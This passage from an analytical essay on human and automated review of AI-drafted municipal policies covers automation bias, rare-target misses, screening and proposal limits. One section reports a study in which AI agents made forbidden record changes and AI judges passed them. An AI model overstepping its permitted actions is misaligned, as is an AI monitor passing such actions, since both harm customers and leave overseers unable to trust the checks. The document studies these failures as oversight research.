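The other criticism is that a human overseer makes a bad system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a false face-recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigators, although by his own account the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the responsibility lay mainly with the people who chose to use the system. The equivalent in the hypothetical city would be a council that buys a poor drafting model, presents its reviewer as the safeguard, and then blames her for the four violations she misses.

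Green's alternative is "institutional oversight", which has two stages:

1. An agency that wants to use an algorithm writes a report to justify it. The report has to consider whether a red line rules out the use altogether, how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If people are to oversee the algorithm, the agency must first test whether they can.
2. The public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the algorithm without its approval. Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar rule for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council agrees.

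For decisions that need a lot of discretion, Green would leave the work mainly or entirely to people, and allow an algorithm only as far as rigorous research shows a benefit. Few government decisions need more discretion than choosing between conflicting public goals. On a strict reading, a city shouldn't let an AI draft its policies until it has good evidence that this improves them, even if a careful person reviews the drafts.

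Other researchers draw less pessimistic conclusions from the same evidence. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence*, accepts that overseers are unreliable but argues that democracies have long dealt with unreliable officeholders by building distrust into their institutions, for example through limited terms, collective decisions and a duty to give reasons. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers can be effective if they have enough power over the outcome, access to the relevant information, self-control and intentions that suit the role.

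Not all the evidence supports Green's view either, as he acknowledges. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score helps child-welfare staff decide which reports of neglect to investigate. A technical fault made some scores wrong, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the wrong scores than the correct ones. The staff could check the scores against information from the phone call and the family's records.

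The remaining dispute is mostly about the burden of proof. Laux and Sterz describe how oversight could be made to work, while Green wants a government to assume that oversight doesn't work until a test shows that it does. Green's position seems safer for a veto gate, because a city that wrongly trusts its reviewer may let the AI draft more than it otherwise would.

### How often officials overrule an algorithm

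From 2014, Polish job centres used a computer score to sort unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result, but according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil-rights group, they did so in 0.58% of cases. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the danger to people who report abuse by a partner. Officers can raise its risk score, but Eticas, a group that audits algorithms, found in 2022 that they kept the score in about 95% of cases.

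Such low override rates suggest rubber-stamping but don't prove it, since officials should rarely overrule an algorithm that is rarely wrong. A high override rate can be just as misleading. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants and tended to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score.

The hypothetical city's reviewer refuses 31 of 400 drafts, or 7.75%, and catches 12 of the 16 violations. Someone who refused 31 drafts at random would have the same refusal rate but catch only about 1.2 violations on average. A perfect reviewer would refuse just 4%. The city can't tell how good each of these three reviewers is from how often they refuse. It needs cases where it already knows the right answer, such as planted violations.

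The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, had 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI. Some got advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. Participants were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, although the participants' own prejudices still had an effect.

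In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The study concluded that people need guidance on when to override a recommendation, and red lines supply some of it. The result also supports Green's view that improving the system can achieve more than adding a person to watch it.

### From individual cases to policy texts

Nearly all of this research concerns decisions about one patient, defendant or applicant at a time. Green defines human oversight as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm makes a specific prediction or decision. Reviewing a 40-page ordinance is different, in some ways easier and in others harder.

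A policy reviewer's job is in some ways easier than that of the overseers Green describes. Green argues that overseers face a nearly impossible task because governments adopt algorithms that predict better than people do, then ask those people to correct the predictions. A reviewer can check whether a clause lets the utility shut off someone's water without predicting anything better than the AI. She also has hours instead of minutes, and can ask a lawyer. But Green's argument applies fully to a red line that depends on a forecast, such as the $120 limit on city charges, if an AI makes the forecast.

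Other differences make her job harder. A radiologist knows roughly what a tumour looks like, but a violation may be a single subordinate clause or a safeguard that the draft leaves out. A radiologist may also learn from a later biopsy that a reading was wrong, whereas the city might not discover a missed violation for years, and by then the policy will have applied to thousands of households.

Automation bias has appeared in aviation, medicine and policing, so it is reasonable to expect it in policy review. The size of the effect is harder to predict, and the city's reviewer may not do as badly as the radiologists or as well as the staff in Allegheny County.

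### A review procedure

The hypothetical city could review each draft in six steps:

1. The clerk accepts a draft only with its full text, the prompts and a signed declaration of AI use. Any later change to the text starts the review again.
2. An analyst who doesn't work for the proposer writes a brief of one or two pages.
3. The reviewer reads the brief and the full text. For each red line she records a provisional answer: crossed, not crossed or can't tell.
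4. Only then does she open the proposer's case for the draft and the results of the flagging software. If she changes an answer, she notes why.
5. She writes short reasons for her decision, whether she passes the draft or refuses it.
6. She issues a clearance number or a refusal, and the clerk files the whole record.

The declaration in the first step will sometimes start an argument. Before a meeting in September 2026, two commissioners in Fulton County, Georgia, argued over the use of AI after one commissioner said that AI had written all or part of some agenda items, according to WSB-TV's *Use of AI in legislation puts county commission at odds* (2026). It is better to have that argument before the vote than after it, but Kingsland's council never had the chance to.

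### The reviewer's brief

Suppose the AI drafts a 40-clause policy on customer accounts at the water utility. Its own summary describes the policy as a modernisation of billing. The analyst's brief might look like this:

| Entry | Customer accounts policy |
|---|---|
| Main changes | New billing dates. Clause 31 lets the utility's director reduce the water flow to accounts in arrears. |
| Drinking-water red line | Clause 31 sets no minimum flow, so the director could reduce it to zero. |
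| City-charges red line | The auditor's central forecast is $15 a year for the average low-income household, which brings the running total to $65 of the permitted $120. |
| Terms checked against the city code | Clause 12 refers to "priority accounts", which the code doesn't define. |
| Comment from staff who would apply it | The billing supervisor expects clause 31 to affect about 900 homes. |
| Legal steps still to take | Public hearing |
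| Unknown | Whether the valves can guarantee a minimum flow |

The analyst has to work from the full text because the AI's summary omits clause 31. The brief contains no recommendation, because the reviewer might otherwise defer to the analyst instead of the machine. Green considers tools that support a decision without recommending one to be promising but still unproven.

The best evidence for an independent brief is the Allegheny County study, where staff with their own information resisted faulty scores. This evidence is indirect because those staff were judging families and nobody had written them a brief. A smaller piece of evidence comes from Kingsland, where the water superintendent recognised the wrong fee when a reporter asked about it, so a two-line email before the vote would probably have corrected it.

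A longer explanation from the AI is no substitute for the analyst's brief, because explanations increased trust in wrong advice in the studies. The analyst also shouldn't ask the same model to write the brief, since the reviewer would then just get the proposer's own summary. At two hours each, 400 briefs would take 800 hours, or about half of a full-time job. A city that can't afford this could reserve the full brief for drafts that affect essential services or household budgets and use a one-page checklist for the rest.

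### Judging before seeing the AI's case

In the third step, the reviewer commits to a judgement before the AI can influence her. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such devices on 199 people who were choosing healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Depending on the device, participants had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away, but they liked these versions less. The result on wrong advice combines all three devices, so it doesn't establish how much deciding first contributed.

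Judging first did not help the 48 physicians in a trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, however. A trial of that size may miss a small benefit, but physicians are more like professional reviewers than online volunteers are, so the city shouldn't count on this step to reduce missed violations.

Asking a reviewer for a first judgement before she reads the AI's argument could plausibly fail in two ways. A judgement based on little information is close to a guess, and she will probably abandon it once she reads a confident argument on the other side. Or she may defend it out of pride, even when it is wrong. A good brief should help with the first problem. Requiring a note for each change of mind might worsen the second, so the note should be short and the city shouldn't hold changes against her.

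Recording provisional answers before reading the proposer's case is still worthwhile because it takes only a few minutes and produces a useful record. Suppose that, on her provisional answers, the reviewer would have refused 14 of the 16 violations and 40 acceptable drafts. After reading the proposer's case, she refuses 12 violations and 19 acceptable drafts. She has dropped two correct refusals and 21 mistaken ones. That is an improvement only if a missed violation does less than about ten times the harm of a wrongful veto, and for drinking water it may well do more. A council that knew this could tell her to refuse whenever the text alone crosses a line, and leave the proposer to revise the draft.

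### Written reasons for approval as well as refusal

*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports that participants in flight simulations showed less automation bias when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Requiring a reviewer to write down her reasons could have a similar effect, but only if she expects somebody to read them. The city could have an outsider read 20 randomly chosen approvals a year and question her about any that seem poorly justified.

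Existing practice often requires reasons only for disagreeing with the AI. Green mentions agencies that require a written justification and a supervisor's approval when staff override an algorithm, and he suggests evaluating whether this helps. On its own, the requirement makes disagreeing more work. In the hypothetical city, if each refusal took two hours to write up, 31 refusals would take the reviewer 62 hours a year. A ten-minute write-up for each of the 369 approvals would take about the same total time. A single approval would still be quicker than a refusal, but it would also take some work.

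The content of the reasons matters too. The AI Governance Institute recommends that a reviewer make at least one documented edit, comment or sign-off before anyone approves an AI-drafted document. Kingsland's anti-discrimination policy would have passed that test because somebody had changed the contact details. A stricter rule would require the reviewer to identify, for each red line, the clause that comes closest to crossing it and explain why it does or doesn't. For the customer accounts policy, she would have to find and cite clause 31.

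The reviewer could ask an AI to write these reasons for her, and a ban on doing so would be hard to enforce. But occasionally talking with her about a recent approval, without notes, would quickly reveal whether she had read the draft.

### Protected time

Clearly, 1.2 seconds is too short for a review, but the evidence doesn't establish how long is enough. A distant deadline doesn't guarantee that anyone will read the proposal. Kingsland's ordinance took nearly 11 weeks to go from prompt to vote, which was ample time to look up the city's zones, but the city apparently had no one assigned to do so with hours set aside for it.

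Council members also need time to read the final text. In Statesboro, another Georgia city, council member Shari Barr wanted to postpone a first vote on a revised data centre law because members hadn't had enough time to study the changes. The Statesboro Herald's *Statesboro council to hold second public hearing on downscaled data centers law* reports that some members asked for an extra public hearing, although the council's rules didn't require one. A gate can build in reading time by setting a minimum number of days between clearance and the vote.

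The city should set a minimum number of review hours per draft and extend the deadline if the reviewer can't put in that time. She shouldn't have other duties that expand whenever a manager is short of staff. With about 1,700 working hours a year, she has a little over four hours for each of the 400 drafts, which is enough to read most ordinances properly and write down her reasons. If the AI drafted 800 a year, she would have about two hours per draft.

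## Keeping up with the number of proposals

A model can draft ten times as many ordinances at little extra cost, which leaves the city's reviewer a tenth as much time for each one. Meetings and training leave her about 1,500 of her 1,700 working hours for review. That is 3.75 hours for each of 400 proposals, or 22.5 minutes for each of 4,000. At 22.5 minutes, a 40-page ordinance would get about 34 seconds a page, with no time left to write down her reasons.

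Veto fatigue is caused by both the volume of proposals and the rarity of violations. A reviewer who has passed 50 harmless drafts in a row stops expecting a violation in the next one. Hiring more reviewers allows more time for each draft, but violations remain just as rare among the drafts each reviewer reads.

### AI-drafted bills in the US House

The House Office of the Legislative Counsel turns members' ideas into legal text. In August 2026 Owen Dahlkamp reported in Politico that congressional staff and outside groups were using Claude and ChatGPT to draft bills, and that the office's lawyers couldn't keep up. He had interviewed eight current and former officials, according to *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws* (Stan, 2026). One person who had advised the office on AI said its lawyers spent longer fixing these drafts than they would have spent writing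 the bills from scratch. *AI-Generated Bills Are Reportedly Causing Problems In The Capitol* (Moon, 2026) lists wrong terms and citations among the errors.

The comparison of times is one anonymous person's impression, but it is plausible. A lawyer who writes a bill knows why each clause is there, while one who corrects a fluent draft has to check every citation and work out what the client wanted. The person who asks for the bill saves a few days by using the model, but somebody else has to do the checking.

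AI didn't start the growth in the Legislative Counsel's office's work. Burke (2025), in *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*, told a House subcommittee that members introduced 6,536 bills in the 2015–16 Congress and 10,564 in the 2023–24 Congress. In the first 60 days of the next Congress, requests to the office were 72% higher than in the same period two years earlier. Stan puts the rise over 13 months at only 5.7%, so timing probably explains much of the early surge.

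In the 2023–24 Congress, the House office prepared 30,494 bills and 21,484 amendments. That is about 380 documents per year for each of the 68 attorneys it had by the end, close to the 400 that the city's reviewer handles. Some amendments are very short, so the two workloads aren't equal, but the office already had a backlog.

Hiring more reviewers helps only slowly. The number of attorneys rose from 47 in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. Burke describes a "training bottleneck", in which the attorneys who know an area of law best must both draft and train newcomers. To give 4,000 proposals 3.75 hours each, the city would need ten reviewers, and its one experienced reviewer would spend much of the first year training the other nine.

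AI-written summaries may not save much time either. The Congressional Research Service, which writes summaries of bills for Congress, tried using AI to reduce its backlog. FedScoop's *CRS tried to use AI* (2026) reports that less than 3% of the results met the service's standards. Those standards may well be stricter than a city's.

### Why people miss rare targets

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly with pictures. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiments, in which Wolfe and colleagues reduced the share of searches containing a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%. Later studies found the same effect with baggage X-rays, mammograms and road hazards.

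*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It separated two possible reasons people miss more targets when targets are rare: a weaker ability to tell targets from harmless items, and a greater reluctance to report a target. Rarity had no reliable effect on ability, but it increased reluctance by 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. Smaller studies tended to report bigger effects, so the true figure is probably lower.

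The same kind of calculation shows what this would do to the city's gate. The standard measure of ability is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of violations she refuses, F is the share of acceptable proposals she refuses, and z converts a share into a position on a bell curve. At present H is 75% and F is 5%, so d′ is 0.67 + 1.64, or about 2.3. Suppose she becomes more reluctant to refuse, and F falls to 1%. With the same d′, H falls to about 50%. She now catches 8 of the 16 violations and wrongly refuses only about 4 proposals.

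Two thirds of her refusals would then be correct, compared with 12 out of 31 before. The finance office would probably think she had improved, although twice as many violations were getting through.

Feedback affects the size of the shift. Caruso and colleagues found more reluctance in experiments where people learned after every item whether they were right. When targets are rare, that feedback mostly confirms that there was nothing to find. Without any feedback, people in some sorting tasks start to count harmless items as targets instead. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* tested both possibilities with experts and novices who looked for cancerous blood cells. According to Caruso and colleagues' summary, rarity made both groups more reluctant when they got feedback but had no significant effect without it.

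A department complains to the city's reviewer within days of a wrongful veto, but nobody tells her about a violation she missed until it does harm, if then. This probably makes her more reluctant to veto too, though the experiments didn't test it. Participants in the experiments also looked at pictures for seconds, while she reads ordinances for hours. But the rarity is comparable, since most of the experiments used targets in 2% to 5% of items, and the city's violations make up 4%.

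*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier laboratory attempts that did not eliminate the effect: making people wait before answering, splitting the picture into two parts, and showing people which areas they hadn't looked at. Results for adding a second reader are mixed. Requiring a minimum number of hours for each draft still protects well against haste, but the city shouldn't expect it to stop reviewers from missing problems because they are rare.

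Becker and colleagues had more success when they added extra targets. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, and 10% of the ordinary searches contained one. Some students also got 50 extra searches, mixed in with the 250 ordinary ones. Each extra search contained a T, and a message afterwards showed where it was. These students found more of the Ts in the ordinary searches than the other students did, and raised hardly any more false alarms. Later experiments suggested that the extra targets worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped only with targets that looked like them.

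Planted violations could do the same for a policy reviewer, as long as they cover every red line. If all of them concerned water, she might get better at spotting shut-off clauses but not excessive charges. The experiment also used a high rate of one extra item for every five ordinary ones. At that rate, she would need 80 planted violations for 400 proposals, and reviewing them would take 300 of her 1,500 hours. Using fewer would take less time but would probably help less, since the benefit grew with the number of matching targets.

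### How doctors respond to drug alerts

Hospital software warns doctors about risky prescriptions, and doctors can usually dismiss the warnings. The equivalent in a veto gate is passing a draft that the software has flagged. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites research in which doctors dismissed between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, with a median of 87%. It also describes a medical centre whose system produced 48 alerts per admission. Staff later judged 92% of them clinically insignificant, and the centre withdrew the system and redesigned it. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* explains that doctors get into the habit of dismissing false alarms and then dismiss true ones as well.

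Doctors can also have good reasons to dismiss an alert. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, doctors overrode 742 of 1,243 alerts about blood pressure treatment. Their most common reasons were that they would measure the pressure again, review the chart or talk to the patient.

The evidence that more alerts cause more dismissals is weaker than the idea's popularity suggests. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings based on patients' genes. Overrides became more likely with each additional alert, but the software repeated its warning at every refill, when the doctor might already know the patient tolerated the drug. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a British study in which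 nurses with more than 20 alerts a shift overrode more of them than nurses with fewer than 10, but parts of that study relied on the nurses' own reports.

A Shanghai hospital provides a partial counterexample. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 123,914 prescriptions that the hospital's software flagged in 2024. In April the pharmacists changed the dosage rule for a children's nasal spray. The software had been flagging two to four prescriptions for the spray a month, and in May it flagged 3,022. Doctors did not start ignoring the alerts. Over the year, about 85% of the flagged spray prescriptions were never issued. The share of all flagged prescriptions that the system stopped rose from 22% in March to 40% in May, then fell to 33% by December. The spray alerts may have worked because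 a wrong dose is easy to correct.

The hospital's alerts had three levels:

| Level | What the doctor had to do | Flagged prescriptions | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 1% |
| Warning | Revise it or give a reason | 68,341 | 54% |
| Mandatory | Revise it | 3,427 | 97% |

The percentages suggest that an alert that requires no response is nearly useless, which is another reason to make the reviewer justify her approvals in writing. They don't measure attention, because the rules forced doctors to act on the mandatory alerts.

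At the warning level, a pharmacist who was online had 30 seconds to review the doctor's reason, and no response counted as approval. Pharmacists were involved in about 1% of the flagged prescriptions, and about a fifth of those reviews timed out.

### What an automated screen can and can't do

Software could read all 4,000 proposals and send only the suspicious ones to the reviewer. Suppose it flags 90% of violations and 10% of acceptable proposals. The share of flagged proposals that are real violations then depends heavily on how many violations there are.

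| Of 4,000 proposals | If 160 are violations | If 20 are violations |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged | 144 | 18 |
| Acceptable proposals flagged | 384 | 398 |
| Total for the reviewer | 528 | 416 |
| Violations among flagged drafts | 27% | 4% |
| Time for each flagged draft | 2 hours 50 minutes | 3 hours 36 minutes |
| Violations that no person reads | 16 | 2 |

With 160 violations, the screen deals with both causes of fatigue, because the reviewer has fewer drafts to read and more than a quarter of them are violations. If a better drafting model reduces the violations to 20, only one flagged draft in 23 is a violation. That is about the same 4% she started with, even though the screen is just as accurate as before.

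The reviewer will also miss some violations in the drafts the software flags. If she catches 75% of them, the gate stops 108 of the 160 violations, since the software misses 16 and she misses 36. Reading all 4,000 drafts in 22.5 minutes each would stop more only if she still caught over 67.5% of the violations at that speed. This assumes that she reads flagged drafts as carefully as before and that the violations the software finds aren't unusually easy or hard for her to catch.

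Reviewers who read a random sample of the unflagged drafts would find few of the other 16, because a sample of 200 from the 3,472 proposals would contain about one.

A second screen would find more of the violations. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) describes a design called Fail-Safe Union, which combines several automatic verdicts and applies the strictest. A language model can make the result stricter but never more lenient, and a missing answer counts as a reason for caution. In the city, a draft would go to the reviewer if either screen flagged it or crashed. Two screens with the accuracy above and independent errors would miss 1.6 violations on average, but would send her 888 drafts instead of 528. Two language models may well make the same mistakes, so one screen should be a set of fixed rules.

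Handschuh and colleagues also want software to accept a model's statement based on evidence the software can check, such as a quotation that appears in the source, rather than on the model's stated confidence. The city could require its screen to quote the suspect clause and use a simple program to check that the quotation appears in the draft. If it doesn't, the reviewer should still get the draft, with a note that the quotation wasn't found.

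### AI judges that approved forbidden actions

A 90% catch rate may be optimistic for a language model. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested AI judges on 2,160 simulated conversations in which an AI agent served airline or shop customers. A written policy limited the changes the agent was allowed to make to the company's records. In one conversation, which was polite and ended smoothly, the agent cancelled a reservation in violation of the policy, and the AI judge passed it.

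Im and a colleague labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the judges' verdicts. They confirmed 11 forbidden changes, and the main AI judge passed all 11. It passed all 11 again when Im gave it the policy, and 10 when he gave it the full transcripts without the policy. When asked twice about the same conversation, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time.

A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 6 of the 11 cases. When given the policy, it passed none, but it also failed 40 of the 55 conversations that the human labellers considered fully correct. A screen that strict would flag about 2,950 of the city's 4,000 proposals, leaving the reviewer about half an hour for each. Without the policy, the same model would flag about 840 proposals and miss 87 of the 160 violations. These are rough illustrations, since 11 cases is a small sample and approving a customer's request is a different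 task from reading an ordinance. Newer models may also do better. The city should test its own screen before relying on it.

A check without AI caught all 11 forbidden changes. It only compared whether the task called for a change to the records with whether the agent had made one. Someone has to specify in advance whether each task calls for a change, as the benchmark's designers had done. The check also could not detect a change that was expected but wrong, and it missed 29 of the 53 cases in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about a change. A city could use a similar check by asking each department to declare whether a draft alters any charge, then having software look for amendments to the fee schedule. This would catch an undeclared fee but not a declared one that is too high.

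Im also tried to stop forbidden changes before they happened. Without any checks, the agents made them in 11.1% of conversations. He added three kinds of check one at a time:

1. A small language model examined each change, but the change went ahead even if it failed.
2. The agent had to redraft a change that failed, up to twice, after which the last version went ahead anyway.
3. A change that still failed after redrafting was blocked.

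The first two versions therefore had no power to refuse. Im compared the third version with a setup that had no checks and found no statistically significant reduction in forbidden changes.

Part of the trouble was that the checking model received only a digest of the conversation. To save space, the digest contained the last 20 messages, each cut to 800 characters, or only the last 8 if that was still too long. In one conversation, an order's status came 950 characters into a record, so the digest left it out, and the checking model rejected a legitimate change five times because it couldn't confirm the status. In another, the digest left out the messages in which the customer proved their identity.

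Im traced this fault in two conversations and didn't measure how much of the overall result it explains. The fault explains the wrongful refusals better than it explains the forbidden changes that got through. A city's screen needs the whole draft, including its annexes and the sections of the city code that it amends, because software that reads only the first 30 pages will miss a clause on page 38.

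### Sorting, rotation and limits

Sorting proposals by stakes lets the reviewer spend her time on those that could do the most harm. Suppose 400 of the 4,000 drafts affect essential services or household bills, and these contain half of the 160 violations. If she reads all 400, plus whatever the screen flags among the rest, she reads 824 drafts. She still doesn't see eight of the violations, but none of those eight affects essential services or household bills.

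The sorting has to depend on what a draft does. The clerk should do it from the full text and send anything doubtful to the reviewer. The proposer shouldn't do it, because the gate is there to check proposers. The House office now lets clients who don't want a legal review choose a "formatting only" track, which frees its lawyers for those who do. That is reasonable for the House office because its job is to serve its clients.

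Rotation is meant to reduce boredom. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared either 10% or 50% of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of rare targets to wandering attention. If that is also true of policy review, shorter sessions and a change of task should help. But two half-time reviewers work the same total hours as one full-time reviewer, and both need training. Burke proposed a different kind of rotation, a "floater team" of two or three attorneys who would move each week to wherever the House office was furthest behind. This would even out the backlog, as long as the floaters knew several areas of law.

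The city could also limit how many proposals it accepts. On 1 October 2026, the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before journals review them, limited each submitter to two papers a month. It announced the limit, a stopgap response to AI, in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September. In October they rose again, to 42,152, according to Times Higher Education. They might have risen faster without the limit, but the total can still grow if more people submit.

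A veto gate needs a limit on the total number of proposals. The council could cap AI-drafted proposals at 400 a year and divide that quota among its departments, which would then have to choose their best ideas. The table compares this cap with other ways to handle 4,000 drafts.

| Remedy | Drafts people read | Time for each | Violations that no person reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer reads everything | 4,000 | 22.5 minutes | 0 |
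| Two half-time reviewers take turns | 4,000 | 22.5 minutes | 0 |
| Ten reviewers | 4,000 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 0 |
| Automated screen | 528 | 2 hours 50 minutes | 16 |
| Screen, plus all high-stakes drafts | 824 | 1 hour 49 minutes | 8 |
| Limit of 400 proposals | 400 | 3 hours 45 minutes | 0 |

The limit is the cheapest way to give every accepted draft a proper reading. It leaves 3,600 drafts unconsidered, most of them harmless and some of them useful. This loss is smaller than it looks, because the council has to vote on whatever passes the gate and could hardly consider 77 proposals a week. A council that wants more policies than one person can review should pay for more reviewers, and use a screen with sorting only if it can't.

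Departments can get around a limit by putting several measures into one proposal. A single text can become very long. The House version of the 2025 defence bill, for example, grew from 1,008 pages when it left committee to 1,484 after 338 amendments. If the city's departments packed 4,000 measures into 400 proposals, the reviewer would again have 22.5 minutes for each measure. The council should therefore count separate measures rather than documents, and let the clerk send back a proposal that combines unrelated measures.

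## After a refusal: the fallback policy, revision and later proposals

The city's reviewer refuses about 31 of the 400 proposals a year, and each time a department still has the problem it wanted to solve. After she refuses the shut-off rule, for example, the finance office still has unpaid water bills and will probably submit another draft, which a model can write in a minute.

### Reasons, revision and return

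When refusing a draft, the reviewer should name the red line, quote the clause that crosses it and cite the evidence. If she writes only that the shut-off rule "harms poor households", the finance office has to guess what she would accept. Objecting specifically to clause 4, which lets the utility stop a home's supply after 90 days, would show the office that the rest of the draft, such as a payment plan, is fine.

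The fallback policy applies as soon as she refuses, without another vote. The clerk's notice should name the ordinance that stays in force, so that billing staff know to keep charging interest and leave the water on.

The finance office can then drop the idea, appeal by arguing that the draft doesn't cross the line, ask the council to change the line, or revise the draft. It can use the AI for the revision, but a named member of staff should list every change and take responsibility for it. The reviewer can explain what the line forbids but shouldn't write the new clause, because she would later have to judge her own wording.

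The city also has to limit how often a draft may return. The reviewer misses a quarter of violations. If a department could keep submitting the same violation and she judged it afresh each time, the chance of it getting through within k attempts would be

1 − 0.75ᵏ

which is 25% for one attempt, 44% for two, 58% for three and 76% for five. She would recognise an identical text, of course, but a model can reword a clause in seconds, and the fifth version may look like a new proposal.

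A ban on all returns would be too harsh, since 19 of the reviewer's 31 refusals are mistakes. If departments could resubmit every refused draft once, unchanged, about 18 of the 19 acceptable proposals would pass the second time, but so would 3 of the 12 violations, and the rereading would take her about 116 hours. Appeals, at the error rates assumed earlier, would let through almost as many acceptable proposals but only one violation. Departments should therefore send unchanged drafts to appeal and return only changed drafts to the reviewer.

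British and American law differ on whether a rejected regulation can be reintroduced. *Living on a prayer (motion)* explains that the UK government must revoke a minister's regulation if either House of Parliament annuls it, but the Statutory Instruments Act 1946 allows the minister to make a new one. In the US, once Congress has cancelled a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, the agency may not issue one that is "substantially the same" unless Congress specifically authorises it.

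Nobody is sure how far that ban reaches. In 2017 Congress cancelled a broad privacy rule from the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telecommunications. The commission later adopted a narrower rule on data breaches that resembled one part of it, and in 2025 a panel of a federal appeals court let the narrower rule stand. The panel read the ban narrowly, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026). Critics warned of a "national template for agency evasion of congressional oversight", as Guillén (2026), in *Appeals court to reconsider key Congressional Review Act prohibition*, reports, and the full court will now rehear the case. (Guillén's article calls the panel's reading expansive, but the critics' complaint makes sense only if it was narrow.)

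The city can avoid much of this dispute by banning only the clause that caused the refusal, rather than the whole document. For 12 months, no draft may contain a clause with the same effect on the same people, whatever its wording, unless the council votes publicly to invite it. The rest of the refused draft may return as soon as the finance office has revised it.

Departments need some certainty too. In 2025 Congress cancelled federal land plans from as far back as 2022. It could still do so because the agency had never submitted them for review, so the deadline had never started to run. According to The Regulatory Review, there is no logical limit to how far back this could go. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Continued Evolution of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) reports that the Government Accountability Office has since recommended that Congress consider amending the Act. In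 the city, a clearance should be final once the council has voted, unless the department obtained it with a false declaration.

### Why the power to propose is stronger

Even with a limit on returns, the department still chooses what to propose, and that can matter more than the power to refuse. Romer and Rosenthal (1978) showed why in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, using a model in which a public body, the "agenda setter", proposes a level of spending. Voters can accept the proposal or get the fallback, but they can't amend it or vote on a different figure.

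Suppose the city spends $20 million a year on street repairs. The council would like to spend $50 million, and the public works department, which uses the AI to draft the budget, wants $100 million. The council minds overspending as much as underspending, so it judges every figure by its distance from 50. The current 20 is 30 away from what it wants, and so is 80. The department therefore proposes $80 million, and a council with an open veto has no reason to refuse. (If a tie seems too fragile, the department can ask for a dollar less.)

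The council likes the result no better than what it had before, and the department takes the entire gain. If the council wants m and the city now spends q, which is less than m, the department can get

2m − q

up to the amount it wants. When current spending is 40, the formula gives only 60, because the council can now fall back on something close to its own wish.

Romer and Rosenthal have in mind a setter like a school superintendent who sincerely believes in the service, so their argument doesn't depend on greed. Staff give an AI the setter's goal when they ask it for the largest budget that the council will accept, whether or not the AI wants anything itself.

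Under a red-line veto, the city's current spending no longer affects what the department proposes, provided the reviewer's veto is the only obstacle. If the line is at 70, the department proposes exactly 70.

| Current spending | Result with an open veto | Result with a red line at 70 | Result with both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 70 |
| 20 | 80 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 60 | 70 | 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 70 | 50 |

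The red line serves the council better than the open veto when current spending is below 30, and worse when it is above 30. A red line is most valuable when the fallback is bad, because people will then accept almost anything to escape it. In the hypothetical city, a budget has to pass both the reviewer and the council's own vote, so the department gets the lower of the two figures. With only the red line, the department would get 70 even if current spending were already at the 50 the council wanted, which is a good reason to keep an ordinary vote after the gate.

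The model simplifies a lot by assuming that the council can't bargain, that nobody remembers last year's budget, and that the department knows exactly what the council wants. A real council can usually amend a budget, which removes much of the department's power if someone has the time and knowledge to write the amendment.

### Choosing the fallback policy

Romer and Rosenthal illustrate the effect of the fallback with a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis suggests that if a new bridge is worth building, its best size doesn't depend on how good the old one is. But in their model, the worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one. If the old bridge is bad enough, voters approve a project that all of them would prefer to be smaller.

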